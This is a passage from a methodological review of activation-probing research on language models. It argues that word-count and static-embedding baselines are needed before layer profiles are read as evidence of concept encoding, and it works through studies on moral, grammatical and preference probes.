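Word classifiers do much worse when the test texts come from a different source than the training texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training set of about 8,000 texts. Its first attempt relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers varied the situations and styles and removed texts dominated by giveaway words. They report that a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. Its best predictors included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" for low stakes.

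The evaluation used six collections from other sources, including medical records, posts about mental health and harmful requests to chatbots. The researchers compared their probe with the best word classifier they could find, which combined TF-IDF with a support vector machine (another simple classifier). The probe used a learned weighted average over all tokens at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. Its mean AUROC on the six collections was 0.916, and the word classifier did far worse.

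A lexical floor depends on both the training texts and the test texts. The weights a classifier learns from one collection may be nearly useless on another, even if they worked well on unseen texts from the first. Studies that plot layer profiles often split a single dataset at random, so the relevant floor for them is the higher one, measured on unseen texts from the same dataset.

This comparison is still better evidence for the probe than the other two, because the probe still worked on texts where the word classifier failed. But the probe continued to rely on individual words in at least some cases. McKenzie and colleagues wrote test prompts by hand to find its weaknesses. In one, a user had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and asked whether this was very wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted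 the word "emergency".

One of the six collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, originally consisted of preference pairs, but the researchers relabelled its texts by stakes. None of the floors in this section so far is for human preference, and the scores vary so widely that a researcher who probes for preference can't use a floor from another dataset.

### Nationality in academic writing

A text classifier can also do badly because it has less text than the probe. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, asked a small open model, Gemma-3-4b-it, to write 270 introductions to research articles. They combined 45 prompt templates with six personas, all academics or students, three British and three Chinese. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each introduction and trained a probe at each layer to identify the persona's nationality.

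The best probe, at layer 18, had a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968 on 216 introductions, and it classified all of the remaining 54 correctly. A separate sentence-by-sentence analysis of the full texts found no significant differences between the two nationalities in structure, vocabulary or stance. The researchers also trained a classifier on the TF-IDF values of the introductions. They argue that a probe that outperforms this classifier must use information that the distribution of words doesn't contain.

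The prompt, however, specified the nationality. Jackson and colleagues left the prompt's tokens out of the average, but attention can still copy information about the persona from the prompt into the activations of every later token. The probe may be detecting the words "British" and "Chinese", which the text classifier never received. A classifier trained on the prompt and the introduction together could identify the nationality perfectly from one word. The large gap shows that the model retains information about its persona while it writes, but not that it has distinct British and Chinese styles of argument.

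In most preference datasets, both completions share the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't predict the label, but it can in combination with the completion, as in a crossed design. It is therefore safest to give the text classifier everything the model processed up to the point where the probe takes its activation.

The design of this dataset can also make a word classifier's measured accuracy too low. Each template produced three British and three Chinese introductions. If one British introduction is in the test set and the other five from its template are in the training set, two of those five are British and three are Chinese, so words specific to the topic slightly favour the wrong answer. A classifier that learns mainly about topics can then score below 50%, which is weak evidence about whether the two groups differ in wording. Keeping all texts from a template on the same side of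 the split avoids the problem.

### Why word counts can understate the floor

A more general weakness of TF-IDF classifiers is that they treat every word as unrelated to every other. Each word has its own dimension (a one-hot representation), so "betrayed" is no closer to "deceived" than to "Tuesday". A classifier can't learn a useful weight for a word that never occurs in training. Scherbakov and colleagues also ignore any word or bigram that occurs in only one story, which is a common way to reduce noise.

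A probe on input embeddings doesn't have this limitation, because it gives similar weights to words with similar embeddings.

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, and the two sides of each pair differ in one word. In 60 pairs, the contrasting words also occurred in training, always on the same side. In the other 40, they are new. A word-count classifier gets the 60 right and can only guess on the 40, so it scores about 80%. A classifier on averaged input embeddings also gets the 60 right, and similarity between words might give it 36 of the other 40, for a score of 96%. If a probe also scored 96%, a researcher who compared it with the word-count classifier would report a gain of 16 points over vocabulary, although nothing in the example depends on context.

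This is the reason for a static-embedding baseline, which should use the same kind of classifier and the same split as the probe. In a study that uses mean pooling, the probe at layer 0 is already this baseline, but a study that uses last-token readout has to run it separately, as the ambition experiment showed.

The high-stakes comparison lacks this baseline, which would be especially informative there. If the training texts often mention an "emergency" and a medical record mentions a "haemorrhage", a TF-IDF classifier may have no weight for "haemorrhage", while a classifier on embeddings could use its similarity to "emergency". The probe's large advantage may come partly from word similarity and partly from context, but the published scores don't show how much comes from each.

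Researchers should still report the word-count score along with the static-embedding score, and treat the higher one as the safer baseline. The static-embedding baseline can also score too low, because it has far fewer adjustable weights and averaging can blur rare words that a count would preserve.

The text classifier should also be as flexible as the probe. When Lee and Kondor tested Pythia, a family of open models, on a task that required agreement between different tokens, quadratic probes scored 17 to 20 AUROC points higher than linear ones. If a study compares a nonlinear probe with a linear word classifier, a gap between them may reflect what the probe can compute from the words rather than anything the model has done. This applies to the high-stakes probe too, because its learned weighting of tokens makes it nonlinear.

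### Whether the probe depends on the words

A high floor shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the pairs, but not that a probe uses it. If a model worked out which character in a story was honest, a probe could detect that and score just as well as one that relied on vocabulary. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the words and see how the probe's score changes.

Scherbakov and colleagues chose ten of their concepts to cover a range of lexical separability. For each one, they found the 30 words most typical of the concept's stories and the 30 most typical of the opposite concept's stories. They replaced every occurrence of these 60 words with a generic noun such as "thing", "place" or "matter", then rebuilt the concept's vector from the altered stories. As a control, they replaced 60 other words in the same way. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, and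 measured the vectors at layers 18, 21 and 24.

The researchers compared the old and new vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. At layer 21, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine between 0.94 and 0.98 with the original. The vector for universalism had 0.91, and the one for a utilitarian "push" had 0.78. In the control, every vector stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the vectors seem to capture the concepts and not only their characteristic vocabulary.

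This is the best evidence in these studies against the suspicion that the vectors only detect particular words. It rules out dependence on a handful of giveaway words, but not on vocabulary in general, because synonyms remain. Replacing "sorry" and "admit" leaves "regret", "fault" and "forgive" in place unless they are also on the replacement list. The researchers also replaced only whole words, so replacing "admit" leaves "admitted".

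Cosine similarity is also a forgiving measure here, because it ignores length. Imagine that a vector is the sum of contributions from 100 related words. Each contribution consists of a part $u$ that all the words share and a part $r_i$ peculiar to that word, where all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The full vector and the one that remains after removing 60 of the words are

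$$100u + \sum_{i=1}^{100} r_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad 40u + \sum_{i=1}^{40} r_i$$

Their cosine is $4040/\sqrt{10100 \times 1640} \approx 0.99$. The vector has lost about 60% of its length but hardly changed direction, and it contains only word information both before and after. Real vectors are messier, but the example shows that a purely lexical vector can have a cosine of 0.95. Running the TF-IDF classifier on the altered stories would be a more direct test. If its AUROC fell to near 0.5 and the activation vectors still separated the stories, vocabulary would be a poor explanation. If its AUROC stayed near 0.98, the masking would have removed too little to show whether vocabulary explains the separation.

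Another result in the same paper suggests that vocabulary does influence the vectors. The researchers built each vector several times from separate sets of stories, and the versions agreed less for concepts whose two sides used similar words. A single measure of overlap in word frequencies, computed without any model, had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.65 with agreement in the middle layers. In all three models, egoism and altruism, truthfulness and lying, and loyalty and betrayal were among the slowest 5% to settle on a stable direction. Vocabulary may not be the cause, since a subtle distinction could be hard to express in words and also hard for a model to represent. But a correlation this strong would be surprising if the vectors had nothing to do with wording.

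The paper also reports how a single token's score along a concept vector relates to the current and earlier words at different depths. In Qwen3-8B, the score's correlation with whether the current word is typical of one side falls from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. Its correlation with the preceding words grows, and is 0.44 at layer 22. The middle layers therefore register more than the current word. However, a running tally of earlier words would produce the same shift, and attention can compute something close to one.

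Text length also matters. When probes used only the first 64 tokens of each story, they reached an AUROC of 0.95 only at layers 18 to 27, but with 128 tokens they reached it at every layer from 1 to 36. The advantage of the middle layers on short texts suggests that the model had made the concept easier to extract there. The longer texts contained enough words for the first layer to pass the same threshold, so a study that defined onset as an AUROC of 0.95 would place the concepts at layer 18 if it used 64 tokens and at layer 1 if it used 128.

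## One probe, four sets of pairs: the moral-encoding experiment

In the story experiments, longer texts were enough to move the layer at which a concept seemed to appear. Reblitz-Richardson instead varied the sentence pairs, applying one probe design to one model, OLMo-2 1B, with four sets of pairs. The sets differ in how well words alone distinguish the two sentences in each pair.

It also follows the model through 37 checkpoints, which are copies the developer saved during training. They are spaced 1,000 steps apart, from the untrained model to step 36,000, when the model had processed about 76 billion tokens. Some tests use the finished model, which had processed about 2.2 trillion tokens. "Onset" can therefore mean either the training step or the layer at which a probe starts to succeed, but only the layer bears on where in the model a concept is encoded.

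The author fitted the same mean-pooled linear probe at each of the 16 layers for every checkpoint and all four datasets.

### The datasets

The standard moral set has 240 pairs, including the betrayal pair. It has 40 for each of six kinds of moral content, such as care, fairness and loyalty, drawn from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement.

The sentiment set has 210 pairs that swap a positive adjective for a negative one, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food". The syntax set has 210 pairs, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. In one pair, "She handed the finished report" and "She handed finished the report" contain the same tokens in a different order. Other pairs have agreement errors, which change a word.

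The fourth set, called compositional, is meant to test whether a probe can detect more than morally loaded words. It has 200 pairs, 50 for each of four constructions. Each pair keeps the action the same and changes one or two words that are supposed to be mild on their own.

| Construction | Sentence | Moral | Immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to … her younger brother today | protect | humiliate |
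| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the … stranger at the door | hungry | wealthy |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister … today | safe | hurt |
| Role reversal | The judge accepted the gift to free the … prisoner from prison | innocent | guilty |

Every pair had to pass five automatic checks. Each sentence has 8 to 20 words, and the two sides differ in length by at most two words. No sentence appears twice. Neither side contains any of 47 strong words, such as "murder", "torture" and "stole". The two sides must share at least 60% of their content words (those left after removing common words like "the" and "to"). In the judge pair, each side has seven content words and six are the same, so the overlap is about 86%.

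Meeting these requirements took about five rounds of rewriting because they conflict. A contrast that depends on several words usually requires changing several words, but the overlap rule allows only one or two to change. The rule makes the two sentences similar, but it also confines the whole difference between them to those few words.

Two features of the data complicate the comparison between the moral sets. The paper describes the standard pairs as single-word swaps, but *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a later study that uses the same 240 pairs, gives examples from the parent collection that differ by much more than one word. In one example, a woman reports her company's illegal dumping to protect the community, while in the neutral version she reports quarterly earnings to the board. The construction process also rejected neutral sentences with explicit moral keywords,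 to keep them neutral. Those keywords can therefore appear only in the moral sentences, which makes the pairs easier to separate by vocabulary.

The label also changes, because the standard probe has to distinguish moral from neutral content and the compositional probe has to distinguish right from wrong. A difference between their results could come from the words or from the concept.

### When each distinction becomes decodable in training

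Reblitz-Richardson measured the lexical floor of each set with a TF-IDF classifier on single words. The onset step is the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. The plateau is this average at step 36,000.

| Pairs | Lexical floor | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard moral | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 |
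| Compositional moral | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 |

Onset came earlier in training for datasets whose words were more separable. With four datasets, the two orderings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, so this result is only suggestive. The author accepts the implication that onset in training can't distinguish a compositional concept from one whose vocabulary is harder to learn.

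The onset threshold is lower than the floor for the standard moral and sentiment pairs. The probe's score of 0.760 on the standard pairs at step 1,000 is therefore not evidence that the model encodes anything beyond the words, as the author accepts.

The standard probe averaged only 0.586 on the untrained model. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so the probe could in principle have used the same cues as the word-count classifier, but it evidently extracted few of them. The score may have jumped at step 1,000 partly because training had by then given related words similar vectors, which would make vocabulary easier for this probe to use.

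The order of the last two rows is uncertain. The compositional figures are averages over four random splits of the data, with onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000. Two of these are later than the onset for syntax, which the author measured on one split.

Accuracy also rises more gradually for the other two probes than for the standard moral and sentiment probes, which go from near chance to high accuracy within a few checkpoints, with the steepest rise around onset. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that a model can pick up local word statistics suddenly but needs longer to learn relations between words. The curves fit this explanation, but they would also fit if rarer or subtler words took longer to acquire useful embeddings.

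### What the experiment says about depth

From about step 4,000 onwards, accuracy on the standard pairs is nearly the same at every layer. In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson reports that accuracy in the finished model was 94% to 97% in the first four layers and peaked at 99% in the thirteenth. The test set has 96 sentences, so the gap between 94% and 99% is about five sentences.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, the author's third study, reports that six probes for separate kinds of moral content together classified 94 of 96 test sentences correctly after the first layer and 93 after the last. Given a floor of 0.86, vocabulary is a more plausible explanation for most of that early accuracy than the usual reading of a layer profile, which would imply that the model encodes morality completely in its first layer and does nothing further with it.

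When a profile is this flat, the peak layer means little. In the larger OLMo-3 7B, the peak layer on the same pairs was 19 around the middle of training and 10 at the last checkpoint. Reblitz-Richardson warns that many layers have close to 100% accuracy and that which one scores highest depends on the probe's random starting point.

The author also tried to distinguish the layers by adding random noise to the activations and measuring how much each probe tolerated before its accuracy fell below 0.6. At step 36,000, probes on the late layers of OLMo-2 1B tolerated about seven times as much noise as probes on the early ones. But activations grow about eightfold between the early and late layers, so the same amount of noise is relatively smaller in the late layers. After rescaling to account for this, the ratio was about two, and the author doesn't claim that even the remaining difference reflects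 a sturdier encoding.

With the compositional pairs, the best layer settles between 8 and 10, counting from 0, once the probe starts to succeed, and stays there for the rest of the 36,000 steps. In the finished model it is layer 7. The same probe procedure puts "morality" at the first measured layer with one set of pairs and around the middle of the network with the other. This is the paper's clearest demonstration that the layer where a probe finds a concept depends on the pairs, but because the label also changed, we can't attribute the whole shift to vocabulary.

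The compositional distinction may first appear before the middle layers, where the probe scores best. At step 36,000, the average over all layers was 0.769. Even if layers 8 to 10 each scored 0.86, the other thirteen would average about 0.75. Many of them would pass the paper's 0.6 threshold for the onset layer, as would the word-count classifier, at 0.63. The profile is probably a broad hump, and a researcher who reported only the onset layer could still conclude that the model encodes the distinction very early.

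### Transfer to a held-out construction

The paper's main argument that the compositional probe goes beyond vocabulary relies on held-out-construction transfer rather than onset. The probe trains on three of the four constructions and is tested on the fourth. For example, it might learn from 150 pairs about motives, targets and consequences, then classify the 50 role-reversal pairs. Nearly all the contrasting words in the fourth construction are new, so memorising that "humiliate" goes with the immoral label would not directly help the probe with "guilty".

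On the finished model, the probe averaged 0.848 over the four held-out constructions, with individual scores between 0.80 and 0.91. The word-count classifier averaged 0.598 on the same test. With 400 test sentences in total, this gap is far too large to be sampling error. When the probe was trained on all four constructions and tested only on new pairs, its best layer scored 0.858, so withholding a construction lowered the score by about one percentage point.

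This ability developed early in training. Transfer accuracy was about 0.55 in the untrained model, reached 0.667 at step 2,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000, and levelled off around 0.82 by step 9,000.

A second test compares the probe with the word-count classifier within each construction. The probe scored 0.20 to 0.28 higher, a difference the paper calls lift. Lift was largest for role reversal, where the probe scored 0.85 and the word-count classifier 0.57. Reblitz-Richardson considers this the decisive case and concludes that "the model reads moral valence from context".

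### Whether the probe could still be using words

The transfer result rules out a probe that recognises only particular words, but not one that uses the meanings of single words and ignores their context.

Suppose that "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" lie towards one end of some direction in the input embeddings, and "protect", "safe" and "innocent" towards the other. A probe that learned this direction from the motive and consequence pairs would classify the judge pair correctly too, even though it treated each sentence as an unordered collection of words. The word-count classifier would fail on the same test because it cannot relate "guilty" to "humiliate", so the results would look much like the published ones.

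The sentiment pairs show that lift alone is not evidence that a probe uses context. The sentences in each pair differ in one adjective, and a word like "excellent" is positive whatever surrounds it. Yet the sentiment probe's plateau is about 0.18 above its lexical floor, compared with about 0.14 for the compositional probe. The sentiment lift is probably this large because the sentiment probe, unlike the word-count classifier, can use the similarity between words like "excellent" and "wonderful".

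A low floor doesn't necessarily mean that the contrasting words are mild. If the classifier gets a pair right whenever it has learned the contrasting words and guesses otherwise, its score of 0.63 on the compositional set means it had learned useful words for about 26% of pairs, compared with 72% for the standard set, where it scored 0.86. The compositional floor would then be low mainly because contrasting words rarely recur. For example, "humiliate" and "guilty" are not on the list of 47 strong words, but most readers could label them without seeing the rest of the sentence.

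The role-reversal pairs are weaker evidence than their name suggests. If the characters traded places, both sides of a pair would contain the same words. In the two published examples, a word changes instead, from "innocent" to "guilty" and from "protect" to "expose", so the token multisets differ. The paper describes the contrasting words as ones whose moral status flips in context, but "protect" is on the moral side in both a motive pair and a role-reversal pair. Its reuse also contradicts the abstract's claim that the constructions share no contrasting words. The methods section says, more accurately, that they share almost none.

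Some labels seem to depend more on the word that changes than on the act described. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner has arguably taken a bribe whether or not the prisoner is innocent, but the version with "innocent" is labeled moral. Sentences can also differ in how natural they sound. "To keep his sister hurt today" is odd English, and the syntax results show that a probe can detect badly formed sentences. If immoral sentences were more often awkward, a probe could also use the awkwardness to tell them from moral ones.

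The target pairs are the best evidence against the simplest word-based explanation, that the probe just ranks words by pleasantness. In the examples of the other three constructions, the moral side has the more pleasant word. A probe that ranked words only by pleasantness would put "wealthy" above "hungry" and get the target pair wrong. The lowest transfer score for any construction was 0.80, so if most target pairs resemble this one, the probe used more than pleasantness. It might have used a different word association, since "hungry" and "shivering", like "protect" and "safe", tend to occur in texts about people who need help. Input embeddings could reflect that association too.

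The peak in the middle layers is some further evidence that the probe relies on context. If the labels were as easy to extract from the input embeddings as from any later layer, accuracy should be highest near the start. However, accuracy could also rise after the first layers because they join the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits, and perhaps because they sharpen a word's meaning without combining it with the rest of the sentence.

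A static-embedding baseline with the same held-out constructions would help settle the question. The paper doesn't report one in the main text or the appendices, and its layer profiles begin after the first transformer layer. If averaged embeddings scored 0.60 on transfer, as the word counts did, the author's conclusion would be much stronger. A score near 0.85 would mean that the probe works without context.

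The paper lists three standard controls that Reblitz-Richardson chose not to run. The first withholds every pair that contains a given word, such as "betray", and the second tests the probe on paraphrases. The third breaks the link between the label and surface features such as sentence length. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer test makes the first and third unnecessary. That is reasonable if the concern is that the probe recognizes exact words, but the transfer test doesn't control for sentence length or naturalness.

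### Limits of scale and the ceiling near 0.77

The compositional result comes from one author, one model of about 1.5 billion parameters and 200 English pairs. The author tested the standard pairs on OLMo-3 7B but had not yet run the compositional pairs there.

The compositional and syntax probes both level off near 0.77, about 20 points below the other two, and the paper doesn't explain why. The small model may represent these distinctions poorly, or a linear probe on averaged activations may be unable to extract more. Reblitz-Richardson proposes testing this with larger models.

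Part of the gap may come from averaging over layers. At step 36,000, the transfer test reached 0.83, higher than the 0.769 average for a probe trained on all four constructions. Weaker layers pulling down the average would explain this more easily than a limit of 0.77 on what can be extracted from the model. Doubtful labels, like the one for the judge, would also keep any probe below 100%.

### How the later papers use the result

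Reblitz-Richardson's next two studies went back to the standard pairs. *Output Dilution* probed OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with 64 small networks called experts in each layer, eight of which process each token. The study trained a probe on every expert in every layer, and 1,020 of the 1,024 probes scored above 75%. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that moral encoding is spread evenly across the experts.

Word counts alone separate those pairs with about 86% accuracy, so a score of 75% is no evidence of moral encoding. The experiment also gave all the experts in a layer the same averaged activation as input. If vocabulary separates the pairs in that input, one would expect an even spread across experts unless an expert removes the difference. The paper does note that early-layer accuracy fell when the author removed superficial cues from an earlier version of the pairs, and that it fell further in OLMoE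 than in OLMo-2.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* cites the original experiment for the claim that moral content is decodable "from the earliest layer". The claim is accurate about decoding but omits the earlier paper's warning about vocabulary. The later paper's main result is that its six probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts. The author concedes that what the directions share might be emotional charge instead of morality, and didn't run the control that would separate the two. The compositional probe needs a similar control.

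A fourth paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), summarises the finding as moral content being learned "early and compositionally rather than as a bag of words". The transfer test supports this only if "bag of words" means a list of unrelated words, since a bag of word embeddings remains untested.

The page for DeepSteer, the software released with the original experiment, goes further and states that the probe's accuracy curve on moral and neutral pairs "reveals where moral concepts are encoded in the network". A user who ran the tool on the standard pairs would get an almost flat curve that starts high, and could easily take it as evidence that the first layer encodes morality.

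## Experiments that hold the words fixed or replace them all

The compositional moral pairs did not show whether the probe used the meanings of single words and ignored their context. A stricter test is to keep every word and change only the order, or to keep the concept and replace the whole vocabulary. Most such experiments are about grammar or abstract patterns, so their results may not apply to values.

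### Subjects and objects in BERT and GPT-2

People can guess who did the chopping from only the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion". In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) examined what happens inside a language model when that guess is wrong, as in "The onion chopped the chef".

They trained a small nonlinear classifier at each layer of BERT and GPT-2 to predict whether a noun is the subject or the object of its verb. Each classifier took as input the activation at the noun itself, not an average over the sentence. They used 864 subjects and 864 objects for training, drawn from treebanks, which are collections of sentences that linguists have annotated for grammar. They also trained a classifier on the models' static word embeddings.

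They classed a test noun as prototypical if this static-embedding baseline predicted its actual role, and as non-prototypical otherwise. For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from layer 0 onward. For non-prototypical nouns, predictions from BERT's early layers followed the word's usual role, and accuracy became high only after the middle of the 12 layers. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

Overall accuracy hides this difference because most nouns in ordinary text have their usual role. Suppose 90% of nouns are prototypical, and a probe gets 95% of those right at every layer. On the other 10%, its accuracy rises from 10% in layer 1 to 85% in layer 8. Overall accuracy is then 86.5% in layer 1 and 94% in layer 8, so the model seems to encode grammatical role almost fully by layer 1.

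Part of the rise may come from how the researchers sorted the nouns. The baseline gets every non-prototypical noun wrong by definition, and some of those errors will be accidents of how it was trained. A second classifier would get some of these nouns right even at a layer with no new information.

Their next experiment avoids this problem. They automatically swapped the subject and object in treebank sentences and tested the same classifiers on both versions, without sorting the nouns. Static embeddings alone give 50% accuracy here, because each noun has the same embedding in both versions. In the higher layers, the classifiers labelled both versions with high accuracy.

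The program moved the nouns but left their modifiers behind, so some of the swapped sentences are odd. Examples are "A hand raises her girl" and a sentence in which an approach shows "a more realistic video to playing Quidditch". But the leftover words mostly point to the original roles, so they probably made the swapped sentences harder to classify.

A classifier might also do well on the swapped sentences by detecting whether a noun comes early or late. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on scrambled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was close to chance, so a noun's rough position is not enough to classify it. The control is weaker for short clauses, where moving words two places can reverse the nouns. In "The chef chopped the onion", "chef" is the second word and "onion" the fifth, so if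 each moves two places towards the other, "onion" comes first.

The classifier could also rely on whether a verb has already occurred. GPT-2 attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so its activation at a subject that precedes its verb contains nothing about that verb. Detecting an earlier verb would be enough to identify most English objects, and is a much simpler task than working out who did what to whom.

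Grammatical role may become available before the middle layers of BERT. The researchers trained the classifiers on ordinary sentences, in which the word alone usually predicts the role, so the classifiers will give a lot of weight to the word and little to weaker signs of word order, even if those signs are already present. The experiment therefore shows the depth at which word order outweighs a word's usual role for classifiers trained this way. A classifier trained on swapped pairs, where the word doesn't help predict the role, might succeed several layers earlier.

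### Greek sentences with the same meaning in two orders

Greek marks grammatical roles with case endings, so a writer can often reorder a clause without changing its meaning. Swapping the nouns in an English sentence would change it. Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used Greek's flexible word order in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*. In one of their pairs, both sentences mean "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", but the second puts the verb first in the relative clause, literally "likes the student".

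The main experiment used 128 sentences and Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a Greek and English model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B. At each of the 32 layers, the researchers took the activations for everything after the Greek word for "that" and reduced them to their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on these four numbers to predict the word order.

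These four numbers, like averaged embeddings, don't depend on token order, so a classifier at the input can only score 50%. Accuracy rose above chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers, and fell towards chance in the last ones. The researchers found a similar pattern with 1,024 sentences and in two related models.

They also trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on the earlier layers. It labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences and 98.0% of the standard-order sentences as standard, for an overall accuracy of 49.3%. Its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to rank the sentences in the wrong direction. The main coefficients of the layer-by-layer probes also changed sign around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that the late layers recode word order towards the standard form instead of losing it.

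The change of sign and the low AUROC are evidence that the format changes, but the 99.3% figure is weaker evidence that it changes towards the standard order. If the direction had only reversed, the probe would have been wrong about both kinds of sentence, but it gave nearly every sentence the same label. That would also happen if the typical values of the four numbers differed so much between early and late layers that the threshold learned from the late layers put every early activation on one side. Such a difference is plausible unless the researchers normalised each layer separately, because activations often grow with depth (about eightfold in OLMo-2 1B). The late layers also contained little information about word order for the probe to learn, since accuracy there was approaching chance.

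The peak in the middle layers is the more useful result for layer profiles. The two halves of each pair mean the same thing, so the probe detects word order itself. It did best in the middle layers even though the model could make the order available just by recording whether a verb or an article follows "that", which needs very little attention. However, the probe uses a four-number summary that discards nearly everything in the activations, and a probe on the full activations might do equally well in much earlier layers.

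### "Room to room" and "to room room"

In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) studied English phrases such as "day to day" and "face to face", which linguists treat as a construction with its own form and meaning. They trained probes to distinguish these phrases from cases where the same noun just happens to appear on both sides of "to", such as "sticking plastic to plastic". The probes were logistic regression classifiers on BERT's activation at the word "to". The training set had 287 examples of each kind, and no noun appeared in both the training and test sets.

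The probe's accuracy was above 90% by layer 5. A classifier on static embeddings of the noun reached about 68%, because the construction favours certain nouns, such as units of time and parts of the body. This baseline received only the noun, while BERT's activation at "to" can also include information about other words in the sentence, such as "sticking". The gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe relied on word order.

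The researchers then rearranged the genuine phrases in four ways and ran the same probes on them without retraining. None of the rearranged phrases was an example of the construction, so the correct answer was always no.

| Altered phrase | Same tokens as "room to room" | When the probe learned to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| room room to | Yes | By layer 4 |
| room to | No, one noun is missing | By layer 4 |
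| to room room | Yes | Layers 7 to 8 |
| to room | No, one noun is missing | Layers 7 to 8 |

In layers 1 to 3, the probe often classified the altered phrases as genuine. It was most accurate at layer 9 for all four orders. Scivetti and Schneider suggest that the words may be biasing the probe in the early layers. They also propose that "to" may attend more to the word after it than to the word before it, which would make a missing noun after "to" easier to detect. Alternatively, "to room" may sound more like normal English than "room room to".

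All the altered phrases have the same correct answer, so a probe that rejected anything unusual would get a perfect score. A better test would include unusual sentences that the probe should accept because they do contain the construction. The delay also varied between orders. The probe rejected two of the orders by layer 4, about as early as it succeeded on ordinary sentences, but needed several more layers for the other two.

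In the same paper's second task, the label is the meaning of the phrase. "Moment to moment" describes a succession, and "chest to chest" describes two things facing each other. The probe had to distinguish these two meanings from each other and from sentences without the construction. It identified close to 80% of each class correctly and already did well in the early layers. The noun is a strong clue, since body parts usually go with the second meaning. The static-embedding classifier averaged about 54% on this task, where chance is 33%. The probe could therefore decode a difference in meaning at layers where it still accepted many scrambled phrases. This fits the suspicion that early success on semantic labels depends heavily on vocabulary.

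### One rule in two vocabularies

The opposite way to control for vocabulary is to keep the label and replace the words. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote sequences in two vocabularies that have no words in common. Each sequence follows one of six patterns of repetition, such as ABBA, which might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other.

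Each test sequence had two complete examples of a pattern followed by the first three words of a third example. The probe had to identify the pattern from the final position, with chance accuracy of about 17%. It was trained on one vocabulary and tested on the other, then the reverse, with 120 sequences in each vocabulary. Learning about "cat" and "dog" as individual words doesn't help a probe with "oil" and "pig". Similarity between words doesn't help either, as long as each word fills the A and B positions equally often.

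A probe that detected only the pattern of the last three words could narrow the answer to two options and would average 50%, because the six patterns have only three different beginnings. AABA and AABB both start with AAB, and the other four pair up in the same way. To do better, a probe needs information from the complete examples earlier in the sequence.

Instead of the whole residual stream, the researchers probed what each layer adds to it:

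$$\Delta_\ell(x) = h_{\ell+1}(x) - h_\ell(x)$$

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a second probe on the same quantity to identify the last visible word. In Qwen3-8B-Base, their main model, the pattern was easiest to identify from the middle layers, and the word was harder to identify at similar depths. They report the same general result in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, although the range was wider in the larger Qwen model and less distinct in Gemma.

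Probing the additions is a good way to study where a model computes something. A probe on the full stream can succeed at layer 20 because of information that layer 3 added, while a probe on the additions is less affected by earlier layers. But even if a middle layer adds little information about the last word, the word's embedding can still be in the stream. The heights of the two curves also aren't comparable, because the probes have different numbers of possible answers and the word probe first compresses its input.

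Zhang and colleagues also found that removing the middle layers' contributions tended to change the output of later layers more than removing the outer layers' contributions. This shows that later layers depend heavily on the middle ones, but not that they depend on the information about patterns.

The experiment gives the best evidence here that a probe can detect something other than particular words or their similarity. It doesn't measure how far vocabulary shifts a layer profile, because the researchers didn't report results for a pattern probe trained and tested on the same vocabulary. Repetition patterns also have no typical words, unlike honesty or betrayal.

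### Shared wording against shared opinions

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* by Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) is the closest of these experiments to human preference. It measures how far a judgement about opinions can depend on wording. It tests sentence embeddings, the single vectors that specialised models produce for whole texts, so its results provide no evidence about layers.

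The researchers used 11 datasets from online deliberations, in which people write their own opinions and rate other statements. For each person, they compared two statements that the person had rated differently. An embedding gets the comparison right if the person's own text has a higher cosine similarity to the statement they preferred than to the other one. Chance accuracy is 50%.

They then made 875 hard triplets by having GPT-4o rewrite each real opinion twice, once keeping the opinion but changing the wording, and once reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. One original begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics", and its reversed version begins "It should be illegal. Religion has a place in politics". The version that keeps the opinion argues for secular legislation in different words. An embedding that tracks opinion should place the original closer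 to this version than to the reversed one.

| Embedding model | Natural comparisons | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
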